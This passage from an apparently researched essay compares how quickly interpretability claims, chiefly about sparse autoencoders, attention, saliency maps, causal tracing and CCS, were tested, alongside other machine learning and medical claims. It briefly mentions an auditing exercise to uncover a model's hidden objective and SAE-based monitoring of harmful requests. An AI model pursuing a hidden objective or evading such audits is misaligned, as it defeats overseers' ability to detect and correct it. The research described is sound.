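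Here too a stronger baseline reduced the SAEs' lead. At Nanda's suggestion, Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looked at what activated it most. The probe for detecting ChatGPT's writing responded to punctuation, and another probe pointed to the same kind of errors in CoLA. Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE much easier to use, because labels and examples for its latents were already online. They also expected an ordinary probe to miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important clue, because it gives a single direction rather than a list of latents.

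Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used this ability to list hypotheses for research outside machine learning. Their method can be applied to a set of headlines and the number of clicks each received. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe what each one responds to. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced about twice as many significant findings as its baselines and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods based on language models.

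In June 2025, several of the same researchers proposed an explanation for SAEs' mixed results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs do badly when the user names a concept in advance, as in probing and steering, and well when the task is to find out which concepts matter. Their examples include a study of human ratings of chatbot answers, in which researchers used an SAE to find that raters often preferred toxic replies. In another example, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. A unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word, and further interventions supported the idea that the model had planned the rhyme.

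Peng and colleagues also give a reason why unreliable latents do less harm in this role. Once a researcher has used a latent to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise and test it without the SAE. That test can still succeed if the latent missed half the surprising headlines, whereas a monitor that missed half the harmful requests would be of little use.

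The distinction fits the results of early 2025, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results, and some of the group had developed the headline method. SAEs used for discovery also still need to be compared with simpler tools. Marks had helped to run an auditing exercise in which investigators tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, a task for which SAEs had seemed especially promising. Searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, was a good baseline. A member of the DeepMind team wrote in the same exchange that SAEs now seemed more like a clustering method, useful for making partial sense of activations, than a way to find the model's true directions. Marks largely agreed and had already been treating SAEs that way.

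### From the first papers to the practical tests

The table measures time from the publication of the two founding papers, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues. It also measures time from the release of Gemma Scope, because all three teams relied on it.

| Test | From September 2023 | From October 2023 | From Gemma Scope (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (January 2025) | 16 months | 15 months | 5 months |
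| Kantamneni and colleagues (February 2025) | 17 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| Smith and colleagues (March 2025) | 18 months | 17 months | 7 months |

Makelov and colleagues had already published direct tests of SAEs in May 2024. The 2023 papers had claimed that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, and nothing in the 2025 results contradicts that. The 2025 tests addressed a somewhat different belief, that interpretable latents would therefore be better for monitoring and control. This belief had developed around the 2023 papers, and Templeton and colleagues had explicitly left the question open in May 2024. The practical tests came 8 to 10 months after their paper. Practice changed unusually fast, because the DeepMind team announced its new priorities in the same post as its results.

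## Later checks on the SAE verdict, 2025 and 2026

The case against SAEs in early 2025 rested on comparisons that could mislead. A low steering score might reflect a poor choice of latents, and a noisy benchmark could distort good and bad scores alike. Between May 2025 and November 2026, several groups investigated both problems. They found that SAEs can steer better than *AxBench* had reported, though still not as well as prompting. They also found that partly random SAEs score nearly the same as trained ones, which weakens some of the evidence for SAEs.

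### Readable latents and latents that steer

The encoder determines which texts activate a latent, and the decoder direction determines how amplifying it changes the model's output. Automatic descriptions depend only on the encoder, so amplifying a latent described as being about cake may do little to make a model write about cake. In May 2025, four months after *AxBench*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed choosing latents by their effect on the output. Their "output score" measures how much amplifying a latent promotes the tokens most closely associated with it.

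Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well automatic descriptions of latents predicted which texts would activate them. They scored steering with the *AxBench* procedure on 100 described latents per SAE.

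Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ties aside, the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. It disappeared among those with 520 or more, although each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer the model best. They amplified one latent at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and favoured latents that caused large changes. The table shows average steering scores on the *AxBench* scale from 0 to 2.

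| How they chose the latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection for steering | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may inflate the result in the last row. Still, both kinds of selection helped on all three models, so *AxBench* probably underestimated what the better latents can do. After selection by confidence, τ between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

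This finding is evidence against choosing an SAE for control based on how easy its latents are to read. It is weaker evidence about individual latents, because Wang and colleagues compared the average scores of whole SAEs.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, 16 months after *AxBench*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic labels with the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A post about baseball, for example, might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". They used eleven forums on subjects such as sports, cooking, law and physics.

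They ran the chat version of Gemma-2-9B on the posts and recorded the share of each post's tokens on which each latent was active. A latent "flags" a post if this share exceeds a threshold. They then scored how well each latent matched each tag:

score = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent flags, FP is the number of other posts it flags, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen chose w for each tag to simulate the tag appearing on one post in a thousand, so that scores for common and rare tags would be comparable.

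Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a latent flags 60 of them along with 20 other posts. The ordinary F1 score is 120/(120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. The adjusted score multiplies the 20 false positives by a weight w, which is about 10 here, and this lowers the score to 0.33. The adjustment favours latents that are active almost exclusively on the tagged subject.

Next, they discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They steered the model with each latent while it answered 20 everyday instructions. With the "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then added a warning about excessive drinking. A judging model gave this answer 2 points for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With the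 "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero.

For several forums, the SAE's average came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters. The result also held at a layer Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop the method. Prompting was still better, and they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different collection of SAEs.

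The comparison with finetuning is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* and did not rerun LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because a simple concept such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They point out that the SAEs' scores for including the concept nearly caught up with prompting's, so easier labels cannot explain the whole gain. This is good evidence that the SAEs improved more than prompting, but it does not show that they match LoRA on the same concepts.

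Using labels also changed what was tested. *AxBench* fixed the concepts in advance and compared how well each method could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched for latent-tag pairs that fit well and dropped the rest. Their result shows that some latents do what their labels predict, but not that someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept will find a suitable latent.

The study did not compare against a difference in means or a ReFT-r1 direction, either of which a user could also get from the labelled posts. In *AxBench*, using labelled examples to choose latents for fixed concepts had not improved steering, so part of the later gain probably comes from being free to leave out concepts for which the SAE has no good latent.

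When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score and chose latents only by the texts that activated them, steering got only slightly worse. The chosen latents also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original automatic labels. So a close match between a latent and a human label was a useful guide to steering. This is compatible with the weak correlation that Wang and colleagues found, since an SAE that is poor on average can still contain some excellent latents.

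Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering with latents for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, where a successful intervention can confirm a label.

### SAEs with random parts

A high score for interpretability is more impressive if an SAE that has learned little cannot get one. Two kinds of null model can test this. In January 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still found features. In February 2026, 29 months after the first of the founding SAE papers, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

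- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and can turn during training, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which activations switch each latent on, and only the decoder learns.

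In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and trained SAEs scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 on probing with one latent, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs, and 0.73 on editing facts, compared with 0.72. The editing task, as in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, was to change one fact about a subject without changing related facts. The next table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

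| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the headline editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The probing gap also grew when the probe could use five latents.

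Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so they can learn meaningful patterns of activity even if their directions are random. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these two tasks, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. Its probing results were still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because, among tens of thousands of random latents, some will happen to line up with almost any concept.

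The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of falling within reach of any latent, but a latent can be useful without reaching that direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a concept, and this baseline is better described as a lightly trained SAE.

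Ordinary SAEs may make most of their gains without moving much further from their starting points. When Korznikov and colleagues checked one after 10% of its training, most of its directions still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting points, but explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end of training.

The editing results need a similar qualification, because doing nothing already scores about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to those scores, but the trained SAEs had hardly any success at editing there.

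Despite these weaknesses, the experiments show that high scores alone are poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's own concepts. Partly random SAEs are a much harder baseline to beat than the neurons used for comparison in the founding papers. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The 2018 randomization tests for saliency maps came with a similar caution.

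### The 9% figure and its revision

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each built as a sum of a few known directions, or features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In the more realistic version, some features were common and others rare. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, all of them common. Common features account for more of the variance, so an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error most by learning those first.

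The February 2026 version of the paper presented this as a result about SAEs in general, but the November 2026 revision limited it to three of the four designs tested. The exception was TopK, the design Gao and colleagues had used for GPT-4. TopK recovered 43% of the features when some were rare. When all were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while the other designs recovered almost none.

The revision also reports results on a separate synthetic benchmark whose features are related to one another, as concepts in language are. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other designs.

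Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK does well because the artificial setting is so simple. On real activations, TopK SAEs with frozen parts also scored close to fully trained ones, which is a reason for caution about TopK's success. They suggest that SAEs fail because minimising reconstruction error rewards any sparse description that works, whether or not it matches the true features. But TopK also minimises reconstruction error, and it found nearly every feature in the simplest setting. The training objective therefore cannot be the whole problem, and the choice of SAE design matters more than the original 9% figure implied.

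### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Differences of a few hundredths decide many of these comparisons, so chance variation in the scores matters. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests that Chanin had helped to build. In one experiment, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The spread in scores gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

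| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing facts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 gap in probing between trained and partly random SAEs would be too small to trust from single runs, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged several. The interpretability gap is also 0.03, but it is larger than the noise, so trained SAEs are probably somewhat more interpretable than the baselines.

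Targeted probe perturbation, the noisiest test in the table, removes the latents associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for other categories. At some settings, scores on this test fell as Chanin trained the SAEs for longer. Another test measures whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the known features of synthetic data, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

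The 113-dataset version of probing, from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, was the most reliable test that measured more than reconstruction. It distinguished SAEs of very different designs well, but not small variations on one design. In a comparison of four such variants, with three training runs each, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each set of training runs.

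These results cast more doubt on claims of small improvements between SAE designs than on the negative results of 2025. *AxBench* and the study of harmful requests compared SAEs with other methods on separate tasks, and the main gaps they found did not depend on SAEBench. Noise is a more serious problem for anyone trying to improve SAEs, because it could hide real progress. Chanin also could not check the interpretability score against known features, because the score requires natural text. Wang and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both relied on this score, which still lacks that validation.

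### Why Google DeepMind released more SAEs

In December 2025, nine months after announcing its negative results, Google DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks in several steps. The team had not returned to basic SAE research, and the release fits the exploratory role that the team had kept for SAEs in March 2025.

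The collection also includes transcoders, relatives of the SAE that are better suited to tracing such steps. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its latents stand in for the block's computation. If researchers hold the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is linear, so they can calculate how much each contributed. For the two smallest models, the team also trained transcoders that span all the layers.

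Some of the changes address earlier criticisms. McDougall and colleagues made a version of every SAE that was trained further on a chat model's own answers, and they trained a few SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. These changes may not solve the problems on practical tasks, since training on conversations had only partly helped in the study of harmful requests.

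The scale of the project shows that Google DeepMind still valued the tools highly. According to the company's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2*, the project required training more than a trillion parameters in total and storing about 110 petabytes of data. The company hoped researchers would use the collection to audit and debug AI agents. Auditing mostly involves discovery, and Peng and colleagues had argued that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in monitoring.

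### What researchers agree on and what they dispute

Critics and defenders of SAEs now agree that prompting steers instruction-following models better than SAE latents do, which Jørgensen and Hansen accept in their rebuttal. They also agree that the choice of latents makes a large difference to steering, that accurate reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features, and that a readable label does not guarantee that a latent will be useful for control.

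Researchers still disagree about whether latents correspond to the concepts a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current SAEs do not reliably break down a model's internal mechanisms. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose as a further reason for doubt. In that study, SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values shared only about 30% of their latents. If training reliably found a single correct dictionary, the overlap should be much higher. A defender of SAEs could answer that a model has far more concepts than any SAE has latents, so each SAE may find a different sample of them.

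Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, treat successful steering as confirmation that a latent's label is the "ground truth". Their evidence is compatible with that of Korznikov and colleagues, because turning up a direction can reliably make a model write about baseball even if the model does not use that direction when it writes about baseball without steering. To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need a real language model for which they already know some of the concepts it represents and where it represents them.

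## The delays side by side, and compared with other machine learning claims

The table below shows in brackets how many months had passed since the first explicit claim that the method explains the model. The first direct test was not always the one people noticed, so the table has a separate column for the "main test", the one that critics and defenders have argued about since.

| Claim | Explicit claim | First doubt | First direct test | Main test | First substantial reply |
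|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights explain predictions | February 2015 | 2017 (23 to 34) | February 2019 (48) | February 2019 (48) | August 2019 (54) |
| Guided Backpropagation maps show what a network responds to | December 2014 | September 2016 (21) | September 2016 (21) | October 2018 (46) | October 2021 (82) |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | February 2022 | October to December 2022 (8 to 10) | January 2023 (11) | January 2023 (11) | None known |
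| CCS finds what a model knows | December 2022 | December 2022 (under 1) | December 2023 (12) | December 2023 (12) | About March 2023 (3) |
| SAE latents are good units for understanding and controlling a model | September 2023 | Early 2024 (4 to 6) | May 2024 (8) | January 2025 (16) | May 2025 (20) |

Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment with swapped neurons is the first direct test of saliency maps, and the pair of randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues is the main test. Makelov and colleagues tested the use of SAEs to control a model's output eight months before *AxBench* began the series of practical tests.

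The replies are harder to compare than the tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention directly, whereas Yona and Greenfeld criticised the randomization tests more than they defended any particular saliency method. The CCS reply was a forum comment on Roger's early experiments, so it came before the main test. For SAEs, Arad and colleagues replied with a better way of choosing latents for steering. For causal tracing, Meng and Bau discussed the results with Hase and colleagues before publication, which may have made a separate reply unnecessary.

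### How the ranking depends on the starting date

Attention had the longest lag between the explicit claim and the main test, at 48 months, followed by saliency maps at 46. Counting from the first paper on each method reverses the order and puts both lags above four years, at 58 months for saliency maps and 53 for attention. A critic could argue that the first fair target for Jain and Wallace's experiments was the medical model of August 2016, which would shorten attention's lag to 30 months.

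The lag for SAEs depends most on the choice of starting date. It is 16 months counted from September 2023, the longest of the three recent cases, but 8 months counted from May 2024, the shortest of the five. One reason to use the later date is that the practical tests were about usefulness, which Templeton and colleagues explicitly left open in their May 2024 paper. The lags for causal tracing and CCS stay at 11 and 12 months because each has only one plausible starting date.

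With any of these dates, the two older claims took longer to be revised or qualified than the three recent ones, but the size of the gap varies widely. At one extreme, saliency maps took 58 months and causal tracing 11. At the other, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested Guided Backpropagation after 21 months, and Google DeepMind's study of harmful requests appeared 18 months after the first SAE paper. The choice of dates can therefore make the field look five times faster or hardly changed.

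### Whether the lags are getting shorter

The two older claims date from within three months of each other, and the three recent ones from 2022 and 2023. None of the five comes from the seven years in between, so the lags form two clusters and can't show whether there was a gradual change. Within each cluster, the lag before the main test was slightly longer for later claims (46 and then 48 months for the older pair, and 11, 12 and 16 for the recent three). If a claim's age were unrelated to its lag, the two oldest of five claims would still have the two longest lags one time in ten. The five claims are not a random sample, and the pattern would be weak evidence even if they were.

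Recent claims have also had less time to show a long delay. By December 2026, a claim from September 2023 could have a delay of at most 39 months, less than the 48 months for attention.

Comparing all five claims over the same 24-month window removes part of this problem. The main test arrived within 24 months for all three recent claims and for neither of the older ones, though Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment would count as a test of saliency maps within the window. Lack of time therefore does not explain why the three recent lags are short. It may explain why these three claims are on the list, since a claim from 2023 could be included only if someone had already tested it.

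Fame probably biases the older cases in the opposite direction, toward long delays. People remember the attention and saliency disputes partly because researchers had relied on the methods for years before the tests appeared. A 2015 claim that failed a test after six months would have had less time to become famous. Histories of the field can add to this bias by concentrating on landmark papers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) divides the history of saliency methods into stages and describes the 2018 randomization tests as bringing "a fresh perspective". Measuring to those tests instead of to the 2016 experiment adds 25 months to the delay.

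Real changes in the field, such as its growth, could also have shortened the lags. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions that year, about ten times as many as less than a decade earlier. More researchers can run more tests, but they also make more claims. If both grow tenfold, the average claim is no more likely to be tested than before. Growth could still speed up tests of the few most widely read claims, and the table includes only claims of that kind.

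Forum posts account for more of the quick doubts than of the quick tests. The two earliest critiques of CCS appeared on LessWrong, but excluding everything that appeared only on forums would hardly change the test dates. The delay before testing would still be 11 months for causal tracing and 12 months for CCS, and *AxBench* would still count because it was a paper.

Open models clearly helped with SAEs, since all three practical tests in early 2025 used Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released five to seven months earlier. Hase and colleagues could likewise run their tests on GPT-J because its weights were public. Access to models explains the older cases less well. Jain and Wallace tested small recurrent classifiers that many research groups could have trained in 2015, and part of the 2018 saliency study used small networks trained on handwritten digits, so lack of access cannot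 have delayed those experiments.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that several prominent claims about language models since 2022 were tested directly within about a year and a half. Faster checking could explain this pattern, but so could the choice of cases, and five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Mathematical proofs

Whether interpretability claims take unusually long to be revised or qualified depends on which other claims they are compared with. Some of the shortest delays are in mathematics written by AI models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and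 a construction that the other two depended on.

A lag of one day shows how fast a check can be when a single wrong symbol settles the matter. Any errors in the other 719 manuscripts might take much longer to find. The lag can be zero if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones before anyone announces the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

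Interpretability has no such checker for a claim like "this latent represents deception", but part of the CCS claim could be checked with mathematics alone. The argument that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss takes a few lines and uses only material from the original paper, yet it took 12 months to appear.

### Performance claims

Most machine learning papers claim that a new method performs better than older ones. These claims are not always tested quickly, even though the next paper on the same task has to compare its method with the earlier ones. Research on metric learning is one example. Metric learning trains a network to give similar vectors to similar images, so that a photograph of a bird, for instance, can be used to find other photographs of the same species.

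Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, compared two classic training losses from 2006 with newer ones published up to 2019. Many of the newer papers had reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, one of the two classics. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each one on separate validation data, most performed about equally well. The table shows how often the top-ranked image was of the right kind, using one of their two ways of computing accuracy.

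| Image collection | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The large gains had come from weak baselines. Some of the low scores for the classic losses seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in a batch. For a batch of 32 images, that means training on 16 of 496 possible pairs, which wastes most of the information. Later papers mostly copied the low scores instead of running the classic losses again, so many comparisons that looked independent shared the same mistake.

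The delay here is as ambiguous as in the interpretability cases. The weak baselines went uncorrected for three to four years after the 2016 paper, but the newest methods in the comparison date from 2019, so the delay for those was at most 14 months. Musgrave and colleagues also credit Fehervari and colleagues with a fairer comparison in late 2019, although it focused on methods from 2017 or earlier and did not address tuning on the test data.

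A similar study of image generators came much sooner. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of one network that produces images and another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions on four image collections, with 100 combinations of settings for each version on each collection. It found no evidence that any version consistently beat the "non-saturating" one from the original 2014 paper. The papers it cites for the newer versions date from 2017, so their claims of improvement lasted about a year at most.

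The results were less uniform than that conclusion suggests. The study scored each version by the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The Wasserstein GAN had a better average than the non-saturating version on all four collections, but the difference was tiny on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) and large only on clothing and faces. Another version did even better on faces, scoring 30.0 against 55.0 for the non-saturating version, but it was far worse on digits. The study therefore qualified the claims of progress more than it refuted them. It also used the equivalent of nearly seven years of computing time on a single graphics processor, more than many teams could devote to checking other people's work.

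Schaeffer and colleagues list further examples in their argument for a conference track devoted to refutations. The next table adds some of these to the two comparisons above. Most dates are known only to the year, so the delays are approximate.

| Claim | Claimed | Tested or corrected | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithms for learning by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning) improve on older ones | From about 2015 | 2021 | Up to 6 |
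| New metric-learning losses far outperform the classic ones | 2016 to 2019 | 2020 | About 1 to 4 |
| New GAN versions outperform the original | 2017 | 2017 | Up to about 1 |
| Networks trained to keep track of their position develop the same representations as mammalian brains | 2018 | 2022 | About 4 |
| A formula gives exactly how much a language model's output shifts when one keeps the best of several answers | 2020 | 2024 | About 4 |
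| Training on a condensed dataset protects the privacy of the original data | 2022 | 2022 | Less than 1 |
| Generative models degrade swiftly when trained on the output of earlier models | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 | About 1 or less |

The claim about mammalian brains is close to interpretability, since it concerns what a network represents, but leaving it out would not change the range of delays. The formula turned out to give only an upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked whether the correction changes the results that relied on the formula.

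They also describe a case in which the first doubt and a full account were eight years apart. Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into vectors, was published in 2014. By 2015, one of its two authors had said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. This information was scattered across internet comments until another paper pieced it together in 2023. The original paper now has nearly 14,000 citations.

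This list is biased too. Schaeffer and colleagues chose examples to show that machine learning needs a better way to correct mistakes, and the list omits claims that passed a test. Some of these researchers had also helped refute claims on the list. They say they rely partly on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques after publication is scarce.

### Systematic data on how long claims wait

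The closest thing to a systematic study within machine learning is *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), which measured how long published methods took to reproduce, rather than how long findings took to be revised. Of 162 reproduced papers, 90 had usable start and end dates, and the median time was 53.5 days, although many took months or years. These times run from the start of an attempt to its success, so a paper that sat unread for five years and then took a month to reproduce would count as one month.

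Its statistical method, survival analysis, would suit the question better than its data do. The method comes from medicine, where researchers need to include patients who are still alive when a study ends. It can likewise include untested claims, each of which has waited at least as long as its present age. In the earlier example of ten three-year-old claims, only four were tested, after 9 months on average. Survival analysis estimates a 40% chance of a test within the first year and a median wait of more than three years for all ten.

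Medicine has better data on the length of the wait. Niven, McCormick and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care*, searched prominent journals for trials of 158 intensive-care practices and found an attempt to reproduce the original result for 66 of them. The first attempt came after an average of 4.6 years, or about 55 months. This is a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few very long waits than an ordinary average. More than half of the practices with a second trial had results inconsistent with the first.

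Even the 48 months for attention looks quick by that standard, but the comparison unfairly favours machine learning. A trial needs hospitals, ethical approval and patients, whereas Jain and Wallace needed only public datasets and some computing time. Niven and colleagues also counted a second trial only if it had at least 90% as many patients as the first.

Retraction records cover far more cases, but they measure how long publishers take to retract papers, not how long findings take to be revised or qualified. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found that the median time from publication to retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days at PLoS, which publishes mostly biomedical journals. This difference probably reflects how publishers handle problems as much as how long errors take to surface. At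 ACM, the main society for computer science, 98.3% of the 354 retractions relate to a single incident. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no process for removing or correcting a flawed paper. A claim about attention or saliency could therefore fail every test without appearing in retraction records.

*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* cites two studies that put the half-life of conclusions in surgery and medicine at 45 years, meaning that half of them are still considered true after that time. Many of those conclusions survive because they are correct, so the figure doesn't measure how long it takes for a wrong one to be first tested.

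### How far the comparison supports the premise

There is no good evidence that interpretability claims in general take longer to be tested than other machine learning claims. In the five interpretability cases, the main test came 11 to 48 months after the explicit claim. For the claims outside interpretability, the delay ranged from less than a year to six years. Both interpretability and the rest of machine learning look slow compared with the correction of a sign error in a proof.

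The comparison changes slightly when it is limited to claims from the same period. The claims about attention and Guided Backpropagation were revised or qualified after about four years, which is similar to the slower metric-learning claims of 2016 and shorter than the oldest of the reinforcement-learning claims. Among claims made since 2022, the three from interpretability took 11 to 16 months, while those about privacy and about models trained on other models' output faced published criticism within about a year. This difference supports the premise, but it is a few months at most. The interpretability claims also appeared in ordinary conference papers and company reports, whereas one of the others won an award at a major conference and another appeared in *Nature*, so both were bound to attract critics.

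Delays also seem to have become somewhat shorter over time, both for interpretability findings and for the other machine learning claims. There are exceptions outside interpretability, since the 2017 GAN claims were tested quickly and the 2020 formula stood for about four years. Whether the trend is real or reflects which cases people remember, it gives little reason to look for a cause specific to interpretability.

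These comparisons leave out claims that nobody tested, so they could miss a real difference between interpretability claims and performance claims. Checking for one would require sampling both kinds of claim from the same year, following them for the same number of months, and counting the untested claims in each group.

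## Why the tests came late

Even if interpretability claims wait no longer for a test than other machine learning claims, the delays are puzzling, because most of the tests that were eventually run needed few resources. Researchers have offered technical explanations, which concern why claims about the inside of a network are hard to check, and social ones, which concern what persuaded people, what their field rewarded and how they worded their results. The five cases give more support to the social explanations.

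### No answer key

Researchers who train a network to recognise birds can compare its answers with the right ones, but they have no such ground truth for a claim that it recognised a bird by its beak, because nobody knows independently how the network did it. People therefore tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame this habit for much of the trouble with saliency maps. A vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture reflects it. Gradient-based maps also emphasise edges, which catch the human eye, so the maps tend to look right whatever the network has learned.

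They also describe testing whether saliency maps help people predict what a model will do, which needs no ground truth. In 2017, a year before the randomization tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this with a model that answers questions about pictures and found the maps did not help. Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak benefit in 2020.

The main tests in the five cases were also possible without a ground truth. Most changed something, such as the attention weights, the network's own weights or the input text, and checked whether the result fitted the claim. The teams that tested SAEs chose tasks that had labels. Having right answers does not guarantee a quick correction. Metric learning has a label for every image, and some of its inflated claims still stood for years.

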